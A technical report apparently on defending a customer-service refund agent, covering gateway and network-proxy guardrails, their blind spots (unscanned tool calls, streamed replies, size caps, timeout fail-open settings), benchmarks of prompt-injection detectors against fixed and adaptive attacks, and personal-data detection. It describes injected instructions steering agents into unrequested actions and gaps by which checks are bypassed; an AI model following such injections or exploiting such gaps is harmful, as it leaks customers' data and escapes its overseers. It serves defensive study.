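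### Checks at a model gateway

A company with many agents may prefer to put the engine at the gateway they all use to reach their models. The gateway can call the engine through a webhook, a web request that one service sends another when something happens. If the egress policy allows no other route to a model, an agent can't skip the check.

Fiddler, a company that sells guardrails and monitoring for AI systems, documents such a connection for a gateway called AgentGateway. Before and after each model call, AgentGateway sends the messages to Fiddler, which replies with one of three actions. "Pass" leaves the text unchanged, "mask" replaces the sensitive parts with labels, and "reject" returns an error. The integration checks for PII and secrets such as API keys, but not for prompt injection.

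AgentGateway reduces each message to its role (who the message is from) and text content before calling Fiddler. This removes tool-call arguments from requests and replies in every message format. If the refund agent's model writes an email containing another customer's account number in a tool call, Fiddler does not receive the email. Fiddler's integration with another gateway, LiteLLM, does handle tool calls, so the gap comes from AgentGateway's webhook format, not the detectors.

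Whether Fiddler scans a tool result depends on the format the agent uses to call its model. In OpenAI's Completions format, a tool result is a message with plain text content, which Fiddler scans. In Anthropic's Messages format, a tool result is a special block that AgentGateway drops when it simplifies the message. Fiddler then receives an empty message and treats it as having nothing to scan. The shop could lose all scanning of its database results by switching to software that uses the Messages format, even if its guardrail settings stayed the same.

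Small configuration mistakes can also turn off checks without an error. Operators can list the checks they want in a header, which turns off any check they leave out. If an operator asks for "pii" and misspells "secrets", Fiddler runs the PII check, skips the secrets check and logs a warning on its server. AgentGateway silently discards headers with the wrong quotation marks. Fiddler keeps no record of individual decisions in this integration, so an operator can't look up what it scanned. Fiddler suggests sending a fake secret through the gateway and capturing what the model provider receives. This is a good test for any guardrail engine, and the shop should also run it with a tool call and a tool result.

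Attaching a guardrail engine sends customer data to one more place. NGINX's *Secure LLM traffic with F5 AI Guardrails* describes a gateway that sends prompts and responses to a guardrail service from the security company F5. If the service runs in the same computing cluster, the gateway sends it the text unencrypted unless the operator adds a policy that turns on encryption. Fiddler's adapter stores no prompts or responses, which reduces the risk from the adapter itself.

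### Text that is too long to scan

Fiddler scans at most 50,000 characters, roughly 8,000 words of English. By default it rejects a request with longer text, but an operator can let the text through to the model unscanned. An agent's context grows with every tool result, so a long job may reach the limit even if each ticket is short.

F5's integration has a similar problem for a different reason. The module that sends text for inspection can read only the part of a request that NGINX holds in memory. NGINX writes prompts that exceed its memory buffer to a temporary file, then blocks them with an error saying the request is too large. Enlarging the buffer fixes this but increases the memory NGINX uses for each request.

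Both products block oversized prompts by default, which is the safer choice. Blocking will annoy some users, and an operator can end complaints about Fiddler's cap by changing one setting. That would be a mistake for the refund shop, because customers decide how long their tickets are. Splitting long tickets before they reach the agent, or sending them to staff, would avoid the errors without leaving text unread.

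### Checks in the network proxy

An engine in the network proxy can inspect the agent's traffic with outside services as well as with its model. OpenShell calls such an attachment supervisor middleware. NVIDIA gives the order of events for a web request:

1. OpenShell checks the network policy and refuses any request that the policy forbids.
2. It selects middleware according to the destination host and runs it in the order that the operator set.
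3. Each piece of middleware allows the request, denies it or changes it.
4. OpenShell inserts the real credentials and forwards the request.
5. When the response arrives, middleware can allow, deny or change that too.

Credentials are added after the request check, so a faulty or compromised inspection service never receives them. If the service denies a request, the request is blocked even if the network policy allows it. In July, NVIDIA documented that this also applies to policy entries in audit mode. OpenShell also rechecked some kinds of requests, such as GraphQL, after each change to stop middleware from turning a permitted operation into a forbidden one.

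For the refund agent, the obvious place to attach middleware is the mail service's host. The inspection service would then receive each email's recipient and text just before the email is sent, and could mask an account number or block the email. The July version of middleware inspected only requests, but the current version also inspects responses, so it can remove planted instructions from a web page before the agent sees them.

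Middleware only provides a place to connect a detector, which the operator has to supply. OpenShell includes a small example that masks one common form of API key, but NVIDIA describes it as a best-effort text transformation that isn't guaranteed to find sensitive values. To detect anything else, an operator has to run a separate service that follows OpenShell's interface. The interface is still changing, and NVIDIA tells operators to expect updates when they upgrade.

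Some traffic stays unreadable even with a good service attached. Middleware cannot inspect:

- raw database connections, or connections that the operator has told OpenShell not to decrypt
- the older unencrypted form of HTTP/2, and tunnels that OpenShell does not support
- the bodies of responses that are compressed, partial or marked as not to be altered
- binary messages over WebSockets, which are connections that stay open for messages in both directions
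- any WebSocket message from the outside service to the agent

If the shop's agent queries its database through the database's native protocol, middleware can't read the query or the result. OpenShell either refuses such raw connections or lets them through unread, depending on the middleware's error setting. The shop could put a small web service in front of the database so that the agent sends ordinary web requests, which middleware can read. Compression is easier to deal with. NGINX removes the header that allows a model server to compress its reply, so F5's service gets readable text.

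Middleware can also read model traffic on NemoClaw's newer inference route, because the shop can attach it to the model provider's host and receive the whole context on every turn. Middleware may not receive requests on the older route, inference.local, because it runs after the network policy check, and the September edition of NVIDIA's policy guide exempts inference.local from that check. A shop whose sandboxes still use inference.local should test whether its middleware receives those requests before relying on it.

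The proxy has less information about the agent's work than the framework does. An email sent to the mail service does not include the ticket that prompted it, so an inspection service can detect an address in the message but cannot check whether it belongs to the right person. The service could match emails to earlier model requests, but the shop would have to build that feature.

### Timeouts and failed checks

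All these checks take time, and sometimes they fail. OpenShell blocks traffic by default when middleware fails, and its newer hooks for web traffic always block it. AgentGateway and Fiddler also block traffic by default when a check fails. This keeps text from passing unchecked, but it also means that a guardrail failure can stop the agent from working. For instance, AgentGateway blocks every model request if its Fiddler key lacks one permission.

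Suppose the shop's engine is down 1% of the time, so 10 of the week's 1,000 tickets arrive during an outage. If the shop fails closed, it delays those 10 tickets, nearly all of them harmless. If it fails open, it lets them through unchecked, and since 20 of the 1,000 tickets contain injected instructions, 0.2 of the 10 will be hostile on average. The detector with the 0.5 threshold already misses two hostile tickets a week when it is working, so random outages would add little danger. Failing open is much more dangerous if an outsider can influence when a check fails, for example by sending tickets that exceed a size cap.

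Timeouts are harder to set correctly when two products are involved. AgentGateway waits 10 seconds for Fiddler by default, while Fiddler's own limit is 12 seconds. If a check takes 11 seconds, AgentGateway times out first and applies its own failure setting. If AgentGateway is set to fail open, the request goes through unscanned, even if Fiddler is set to fail closed. For Fiddler's setting to apply to slow checks, the operator would have to lower Fiddler's limit below 10 seconds.

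The time limit also affects which detectors an operator can use. In July, OpenShell gave a middleware service half a second by default, with a maximum of 30 seconds. A small classifier can usually finish within the default limit, but an LLM judging a long email often can't. If an operator adopts a slower detector without raising the limit, fail-closed settings will block many harmless requests.

### Streamed replies

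Many applications stream a model's reply, passing on each piece of text as the model writes it. This makes it hard to check the reply as a whole. By default, AgentGateway forwards the stream immediately and runs the guardrails once the reply is complete. By then the recipient already has the text, so masking or rejecting it has no effect, and AgentGateway doesn't report an error.

AgentGateway has an optional setting that holds the stream and checks it in batches of about 1 KB, or roughly 1,000 characters. The batches overlap by 256 bytes so that the check can catch short patterns that cross from one batch to the next. AgentGateway releases each batch that passes and sends an error in place of one that fails. If a 3,000-character reply had an account number near the end, AgentGateway would already have sent the first two batches when the third failed. The setting also can't catch a problem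 that becomes clear only from the whole reply.

The batches help only with rejection. AgentGateway can't rewrite text within a stream, so if Fiddler flags an account number for masking, the number goes out unchanged whether or not the setting is on. A company that relies on masking replies should turn streaming off. NVIDIA's LangChain component doesn't support streaming at all.

Waiting several seconds for a complete reply is a real drawback for a customer chatting with an agent. The refund agent works through tickets in the background and nobody watches it write, so turning streaming off has almost no downside for the shop.

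### Coverage of the refund agent's text

The table below compares the three attachments for text that the agent handles, excluding the shop's own instructions. It assumes that the ticket is in the user's message, the database uses its native protocol, and no text exceeds a size cap. The framework column covers NVIDIA's LangChain component without extra execution rails. For OpenShell, the table assumes middleware on both the mail service's and the model provider's hosts, the newer inference route, and uncompressed replies. "Yes" means that the engine receives the text, whether or not its detectors would recognize a problem.

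OpenShell's column has the fewest gaps because the proxy handles both the mail and the model traffic, and each model request contains the whole context. The proxy can't read the database result on its way from the database, but it can when the agent sends the result to the model. This coverage takes the most work, since the shop has to run its own inspection service and extract tool calls from the model provider's format. A small shop could sensibly start by checking requests to the mail service, because every email the agent sends has to pass through that service.

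| Text | NeMo Guardrails in LangChain | Fiddler with AgentGateway | OpenShell middleware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff request and ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the model request |
| Database query | No | No | Only in the model's reply |
| Database result | No | Only in OpenAI's Completions format | Only in the next model request |
| Outgoing email | No | No | Yes, in the model's reply and the request to the mail service |
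| Mail service's response | No | Only in OpenAI's Completions format | Yes, on arrival and in the next model request |
| Closing note | Yes | Yes, but too late to mask if streamed | Yes, in the model's reply |

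## Detecting prompt injection with classifiers

A guardrail engine has to decide whether a ticket or database result it receives contains an injection. The simplest method is to search for fixed patterns, as OpenClaw's built-in checks do. Such searches are fast, need almost no compute and show developers which phrase triggered an alarm. However, they match only wording, not meaning. A customer's note that says "please ignore my previous message, I've found the receipt" resembles a typical attack phrase, while a hostile request in ordinary business language may match no pattern.

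Classifiers learn from examples what hostile text looks like. Most are small models called encoders, which only score text, but an operator can also use a full LLM as a judge.

### How an encoder scores a text

An encoder converts text into numbers that represent its meaning. Developers turn one into an injection detector by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labeled examples. Meta made Prompt Guard 2 this way, and Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe it as part of the company's open-source guardrail engine. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, did the same with a detector now called PIGuard. Training works roughly like this:

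1. The developers collect texts and label each one *y* = 0 for harmless or *y* = 1 for an injection. Li and Liu used 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets.
2. A tokenizer splits each text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
3. The encoder processes the tokens and produces two numbers, *z*₀ for "harmless" and *z*₁ for "injection". A formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1: *p* = e^*z*₁ / (e^*z*₀ + e^*z*₁).
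4. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is large when the detector is confident and wrong.

If a ticket gets *z*₀ = 1 and *z*₁ = 3, its score is about 0.88. The engine flags it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Many encoders accept only 512 tokens at a time, a little under 400 words of English. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors, following each developer's instructions for longer texts. For Prompt Guard 2, Liu split the text into 512-token windows and used the highest score from any window. Each additional window is another chance for a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of harmless texts that are four windows long. Other detectors, including PIGuard, ignored everything after the first 512 tokens.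 With such short windows, a detector may never see part of a text or may judge an instruction without its context.

Encoders are fast. On a data-center GPU, the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens, and the 22M version takes 19 milliseconds. Both times are well within the half-second that OpenShell allowed middleware by default in July.

Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to detect only explicit jailbreaks, meaning text openly meant to override a model's rules. They chose this narrow target because the first Prompt Guard raised too many false alarms. It was meant to detect any text that might divert a model from its goal, but it had no information about what the user wanted. On Meta's private English test of explicit jailbreaks, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% with the first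 version to 97.5% with the second. But Prompt Guard 2 may well miss a calmly worded request in a delivery note for a copy of the customer list, because such a request is not an explicit jailbreak.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Words such as "ignore" are much more common in attacks than in ordinary text, so a detector can do well in training by relying on these words. To measure this, Li and Liu compared word frequencies in hostile and harmless datasets to find words typical of attacks, then had an LLM write 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three of these words. Four open-source detectors of the time classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, while random guessing would get 50%.

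To remedy this, Li and Liu ran each token in the encoder's vocabulary on its own through the trained detector. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the biased tokens and added them to the training data. The resulting detector averaged more than 83% accuracy across harmless texts, hostile texts and the trigger-word sentences.

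Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, report an even larger improvement. Their detector at first flagged 65.2% of Li and Liu's harmless sentences, but only 0.6% after they added sentences of that type to its training data. Some of the gain probably comes from the detector learning patterns specific to this small dataset, so the rate on the shop's real tickets would probably be higher than 0.6%.

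The problem is harder for agents, because tool outputs often contain instructions that the agent should follow. A checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, or a courier's email may ask for an order number before releasing a parcel. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following such instructions. PIGuard and a detector from the security company ProtectAI so often confused these instructions with injections that the agent completed almost no tasks. Better-worded training examples won't fully solve this, because the detector also needs to know the agent's task. The courier's request, for example, is suspicious unless the agent is arranging a return.

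### Judges that know the task

An LLM judge can take the task into account. Liu built two simple judges by giving a general-purpose model the user's request and one tool output, and asking it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the output tries to make the assistant do something the user did not request. Liu computed a score from the probabilities of the two answers, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), which an operator can compare with a threshold, as with an encoder's score.

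Meta's AlignmentCheck, an experimental part of LlamaFirewall, checks the agent's actions instead of the incoming text. After each step, it gives an LLM the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps and the action the agent has just chosen. The LLM decides whether the action serves the goal. If the refund agent were asked to handle a complaint about a kettle and chose to email other customers' order histories, AlignmentCheck would have a good chance of detecting this, even if the injection looked innocent. The LLM's prompt leaves out raw tool outputs, to reduce the risk that an injection misleads the LLM too.

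Chennabasappa and colleagues tested both tools on recorded runs of ten older models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks but also interrupted about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed. It is also slow, taking 0.9 and 1.5 seconds for two checks in an example that Meta published. Smaller judge models caused far more false alarms. The attacks all used one well-known template, so the table provides little evidence about subtler ones.

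AlignmentCheck would have difficulty with the refund agent because the goal "Handle this ticket" is vague. Emailing the finance desk to request a refund fits that goal, even when an injected instruction has caused the agent to approve a refund that nobody is owed. A more specific request would give the judge more detail to check the agent's actions against.

Current frontier models are much stronger than the judges in these tests, but they still raise many false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected web pages that a browser agent had encountered between September 2025 and September 2026, including more than 32,000 with real injections. Models then classified each page and a clean copy of it. GPT-6 Astra detected 96–97% of the attacked pages but flagged 14–15% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4–5% of the clean pages but missed at least a fifth of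 the attacks. The models weren't shown the user's task, and they may do better when they know it.

Chen and colleagues also ran the models as agents on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to classify it. A separate check can therefore help even if it uses the same model as the agent.

### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

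Companies often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu's October 2026 study tested whether those scores predict how well a detector works inside an agent.

AgentDojo lists the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran those calls without any LLM or attack to get 339 tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then put attacks into the simulated data, ran the calls again, and labeled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version. With three attack templates, this produced 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones. An earlier attempt to label outputs by searching for the attack's exact text had failed because AgentDojo reformats long passages.

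The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, so it is the closest of the three to the refund shop. Replaying its tool calls gave 1,533 harmless outputs. Because τ-bench has no built-in attacks, Liu added hostile instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write, and obtained 584 injected outputs. The third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers with inserted instructions, so it tests detectors on documents rather than on an agent's tool outputs.

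For each benchmark, Liu set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then measured the share of injections it caught. The last three columns below give these detection rates for eight of the detectors and both judges. The first two columns use the detectors' default thresholds. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of the task's harmless outputs.

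| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
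| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B judge | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A company that chose by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which caught 95.1% of the attacks there but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks but caught 37.7% on BIPIA. Across all fifteen detectors, the rank correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was only 0.28. Fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but these results give little reason to expect a ranking on one kind of text to hold on another.

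False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo generally did so on τ-bench too (rank correlation 0.67). How often a detector flagged ordinary prose was a poor guide to how often it flagged harmless benchmark outputs. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 1.2% of harmless business emails but 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message saying that a password had been updated.

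Formatting explains some of these errors. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and kept only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no loss of detection. This is an easy improvement for anyone already using PIGuard. However, PIGuard still performed poorly at low false-positive rates, catching only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks with the threshold set for 1% false positives.

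All of these detection rates are probably a little too high, because Liu picked each threshold using the same harmless texts that the test used, while a real operator has to choose it in advance. Each judge used a single prompt. The Llama judge's 55.3% is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%. The study left out commercial detectors available only through a company's own service. Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy data, so rates may differ on real web pages and database records.

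### The role of training data

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could check why it did so well on BIPIA. The data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data. Liu's main results use only the test half, and none of those attacks were in the data. PIGuard's results therefore don't simply reflect memorization, but it was trained on the same kinds of emails and tables, with attacks from the same source.

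PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts and never inside a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs with new ones. Training on the attack's wording evidently did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

Horizon-Labs showed the opposite pattern. Liu searched its five training datasets that contained agent or tool-output attacks and found instructions planted in documents and tool responses, but no attacks from any of the three benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works best on inputs with the same form as its training data.

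This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main results. Liu could audit only two detectors, and the search found exact copies, not paraphrases. The τ-bench comparison had only nine unseen attack instructions. Horizon-Labs also accepts 2,048 tokens at a time, while PIGuard accepts 512, which could explain some of Horizon-Labs's lead. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks, and Meta does not report training it on agent-style inputs, so such training can't be strictly necessary.

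Attacks also change over time, as Hashmi and colleagues found using data from a public competition to attack an email assistant. They trained a classifier to predict which emails would get past the assistant's defenses. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.82 when the training and test data were both drawn at random from the competition's two phases. The score fell to 0.46 when they trained on the first phase and tested on the second. The second test is closer to real use, because operators train on past attacks and have to detect new ones.

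One way to discourage shortcuts is to train on matched pairs. Chen and colleagues used each attacked page, *x*⁺, together with its clean copy, *x*⁻. If *f*(*x*) is the detector's raw score before conversion to a probability, their training minimizes

½[BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻)).

BCE is the same loss as in step 4 above. The last term penalizes the detector unless the attacked page scores higher than its clean copy by a margin of about *m*, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The two pages share their topic, layout and harmless instructions, so the detector can lower the penalty only by responding to the injection. The resulting detector, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, caught 92–98% of attacks and flagged 1–7% of clean pages. It cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.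 However, its training and test pages came from the same collection, and Liu's results suggest that it would do worse on data like the shop's database records.

### Attacks that most detectors miss

The attacks in AgentDojo all try to make the agent take a consequential action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes instructions to perform unrelated, harmless tasks, and these were the hardest to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of them, helped by its training on BIPIA. The next best detector caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

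These misses may not matter much to the refund shop, since a ticket that makes the agent write a poem wastes little more than computing time. An injection that changed an answer staff relied on would be more serious. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of BIPIA's instructions to alter the answer to the user's own question, although it caught more than 60% of attacks involving code. Liu asked the judge about unrequested actions and tasks, which may explain the gap. Liu did not try other prompts, so it is unclear how many more attacks a broader question would catch or how many more false alarms it would cause.

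Sheltron can also take the user's request as input, although its developers don't document this use. Giving it the request reduced its detection rate on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0%. Information about the task helps only if the detector has learned to use it.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

In the shop's hypothetical week, 2% of tickets were hostile. Injections in tool outputs are likely to be much rarer, because most database results and delivery receipts contain nothing written by outsiders. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 tool outputs, 10 of which contain an injection. The shop screens them with Prompt Guard 2, which performs as Liu measured on AgentDojo, with a 69.4% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate.

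- The detector catches 0.694 × 10, or about 7, of the injected outputs.
- It also flags 0.01 × 9,990, or about 100, of the harmless ones.

Only about one alarm in 15 is real. If staff spend two minutes on each alarm, they will need more than three and a half hours to find seven attacks, and the classifier will miss three others.

If π is the share of outputs that contain an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

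π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

A better detection rate would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 10 injections would still raise 100 false alarms. To make half the alarms real, the shop would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.07%, or 7 in every 10,000 harmless outputs.

Some detectors may be that good, but Liu's tests are too small to show it. At its default threshold, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 clean outputs from the two agent benchmarks. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.16%, or 16 in 10,000 clean outputs. Its detection rate at this strict threshold is probably lower than the rates in the table.

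Chen and colleagues' data show the same problem in practice. Over about a year, the browser agent's classifier flagged roughly 603,000 pages. The researchers added pages that matched fixed patterns, removed duplicates and had three LLMs vote twice on each of the remaining 1.09 million pages. A page counted as an injection if it received at least four of the six votes, and only 5.3% did. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. The LLMs may have missed some real injections, but they would have had to miss a great many for most of the classifier's flags to be correct.

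### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

A false alarm can also stop the agent from finishing its task, and each additional tool call is another chance for this to happen. If a detector flags a share *f* of harmless outputs, a task has *n* outputs and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one output is flagged is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

AgentDojo's 97 tasks produced 339 outputs, an average of about 3.5 per task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, so the formula predicts that it would block about 70% of the tasks (1 − 0.705^3.5), whereas Liu measured 59.8%.

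The difference probably arises mainly because the errors are not independent. If PIGuard flags one banking record because of its format, it is likely to flag the next record in the same format, and the second false alarm can't block a task that the first has already blocked. PIGuard wrongly flagged 100 outputs, but they fell in only 58 tasks.

The tasks also differ in length, which lowers the share of tasks blocked even when errors are independent. If half the tasks had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but the formula would give 29.5% for the short tasks and about 88% for the long ones, or 59% overall. This example is extreme, and length is unlikely to fully explain PIGuard's result. ProtectAI v2 flagged almost the same share of outputs on the same tasks and blocked 69.1% of the tasks, close to the predicted 71%. The first Prompt Guard flagged slightly more outputs,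 31.9%, but blocked only 53.6% of the tasks. Since all three detectors ran on the same tasks, the differences must come largely from how their errors clustered. Chance may also play a part, because the 95% interval for PIGuard's result runs from 51% to 70%.

The formula is a reasonable first estimate for most detectors worth using. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would block about 3.5% of AgentDojo-sized tasks. It would block about 7% of Li, Wen and colleagues' tasks, which take 7.1 steps on average. An agent that made 50 tool calls would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

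The refund shop can measure this without collecting attacks. It could save the tool outputs from a few hundred ordinary tickets, have staff confirm they are harmless, and count how many tickets the detector would have interrupted. Liu recommends a similar test.

### Adaptive attackers and newer detectors

Liu's attacks all came from fixed public collections, whereas real attackers can change their approach when one fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors against attackers who adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors, including ProtectAI and Prompt Guard, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. This benefit matters because Chen and colleagues classed 96% of the injections in their collection as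 explicit in style.

Researchers have since tried to train detectors that hold up better. In August 2026, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, introduced CAD. (Its lead author, Buzhao Liu, is not the Zhuowen Liu who compared the fifteen detectors.) CAD scores each sentence of a tool output separately and deletes the ones it flags, so the agent keeps the rest. To score a sentence *s*ⱼ in a document *s*, given the user's request *q*, it uses an encoder φ to build two sets of numbers:

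φ(*s*ⱼ) and φ(*q*, *s*) − φ(*q*, *s* without *s*ⱼ).

A small classifier uses two representations of a sentence to decide whether it belongs in a document. One represents the sentence by itself, and the other represents how much the sentence changes the meaning of the request and document taken together. For example, if the request is to handle a parcel, "leave it with the neighbor" belongs in the delivery note, but a demand for other customers' records doesn't.

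The researchers tested CAD on AgentDojo with an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to mislead. The table gives results for CAD before any training against adaptive attacks.

| Detector | Tasks completed with no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
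| ProtectAI v2 | 47.4% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack here but caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo attacks in the fifteen-detector study. A difference in threshold probably explains most of this gap. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the attacks in the earlier study but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. The table shows that with such a low threshold, the agent completed about a third fewer tasks than it did without PIGuard.

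Prompt Guard 2 has the opposite problem. It caught most AgentDojo attacks at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, but it barely reduced successful attacks in this table. If it ran at its default threshold, which flags almost nothing harmless, it may have missed many attacks that a lower threshold would have caught. Operators who install Prompt Guard 2 should therefore try lower thresholds on their own data.

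The researchers hardened CAD by adding reworded attacks to its training data. The hardened version could reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to below 10% with almost no further loss of completed tasks, or to zero with a modest loss. These results partly reflect familiar material, because an LLM had generated CAD's training data from examples in three of AgentDojo's four task groups. On AgentDyn, where the tasks were unfamiliar and more complicated, the unhardened version let 8.6% of adaptive attacks succeed and reduced the share of completed tasks from 46.7% to 36.7%.

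Other researchers train the agent's own model to resist adaptive attacks. *SecPO* (2026) reports that three such attacks succeeded at most 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% against an earlier model trained to resist injection.

The best amount of hardening for CAD depended heavily on the type of task. Training on more reworded attacks made the agent much safer on banking tasks with almost no downside, but on software-development tasks it made CAD block a lot of useful text and stopped few additional attacks. A refund agent handles payments but also reads long, untidy messages from customers, so neither result reliably predicts how CAD would perform there.

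## Detecting personal data

A detector for personal data usually has to find the exact text to hide, whereas an injection detector can give a whole ticket one score. When a customer includes her phone number in a complaint about a kettle, the shop wants to mask the number and keep the rest. Detectors find such data with fixed patterns, models that recognize names, or classifiers that label every token. Many products combine these methods.

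### Patterns and checksums

Some personal data has a predictable format. An email address contains an @ sign followed by a domain name, and most payment cards have 16 digits. A pattern search finds such strings quickly, but a 16-digit string could also be a parcel number. Detectors can rule out many of these with a checksum, a calculation that valid card numbers pass and most other numbers fail. Card companies use the Luhn check:

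1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Subtract 9 from any doubled digit that is now above 9.
3. Add up all the digits. For a valid card number, the total is a multiple of 10.

In 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number developers use for testing, the checksum doubles the 4 and seven of the 1s, giving an 8 and seven 2s. With the eight remaining 1s, the total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, so the number passes. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes, so if the shop's parcel numbers have 16 digits, the detector will mistake roughly 10% of them for card numbers.

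*GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a system that detects personal data using rules for fixed formats and a small model for the rest. On a benchmark called PII-Bench, the rules' F1 scores, which account for both missed items and false alarms, were 100% for email addresses, 95.5% for bank cards and 88.0% for Russian taxpayer numbers. Such rules are little help with names, which have no fixed format.

### Named-entity recognition

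Named-entity recognition finds names of people, places and organizations in text, usually with a trained model. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, combines it with pattern matching. Uppala (2026) ran Presidio with its default settings in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, an independent comparison of PII detectors. A general English model from the spaCy software library looked for names, while built-in recognizers looked for phone numbers, payment cards, US social security numbers and other formatted data.

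Developers normally train these models to find every name, but a privacy tool should mainly find names that identify private people. In a customer's support ticket, "Russell Hobbs" is a brand of kettle, but a model could easily label it as a person. Masking it would hide which product the customer is complaining about.

### How Privacy Filter labels a text

OpenAI (2026) tried to make this distinction with Privacy Filter, a free model released in April. Companies can run it on their own machines, so they don't have to send unmasked text to another provider.

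Privacy Filter is a token classifier, which labels each token instead of scoring the whole text. OpenAI started with a small language model that predicted the next token, replaced its output layer with one that scores labels, and let the model use the text on both sides of each token. It then trained the model on labeled public and synthetic texts. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for each token, because each layer uses only 4 of its 128 groups of parameters, called experts.

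The filter looks for eight kinds of data: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates such as birthdays, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each kind has four labels. B marks the beginning of a span, I the inside, E the end, and S a single-token span. With O for ordinary text, that makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels. If each word is one token, the correct labels for "Maria Okafor called" are B-person, E-person and O.

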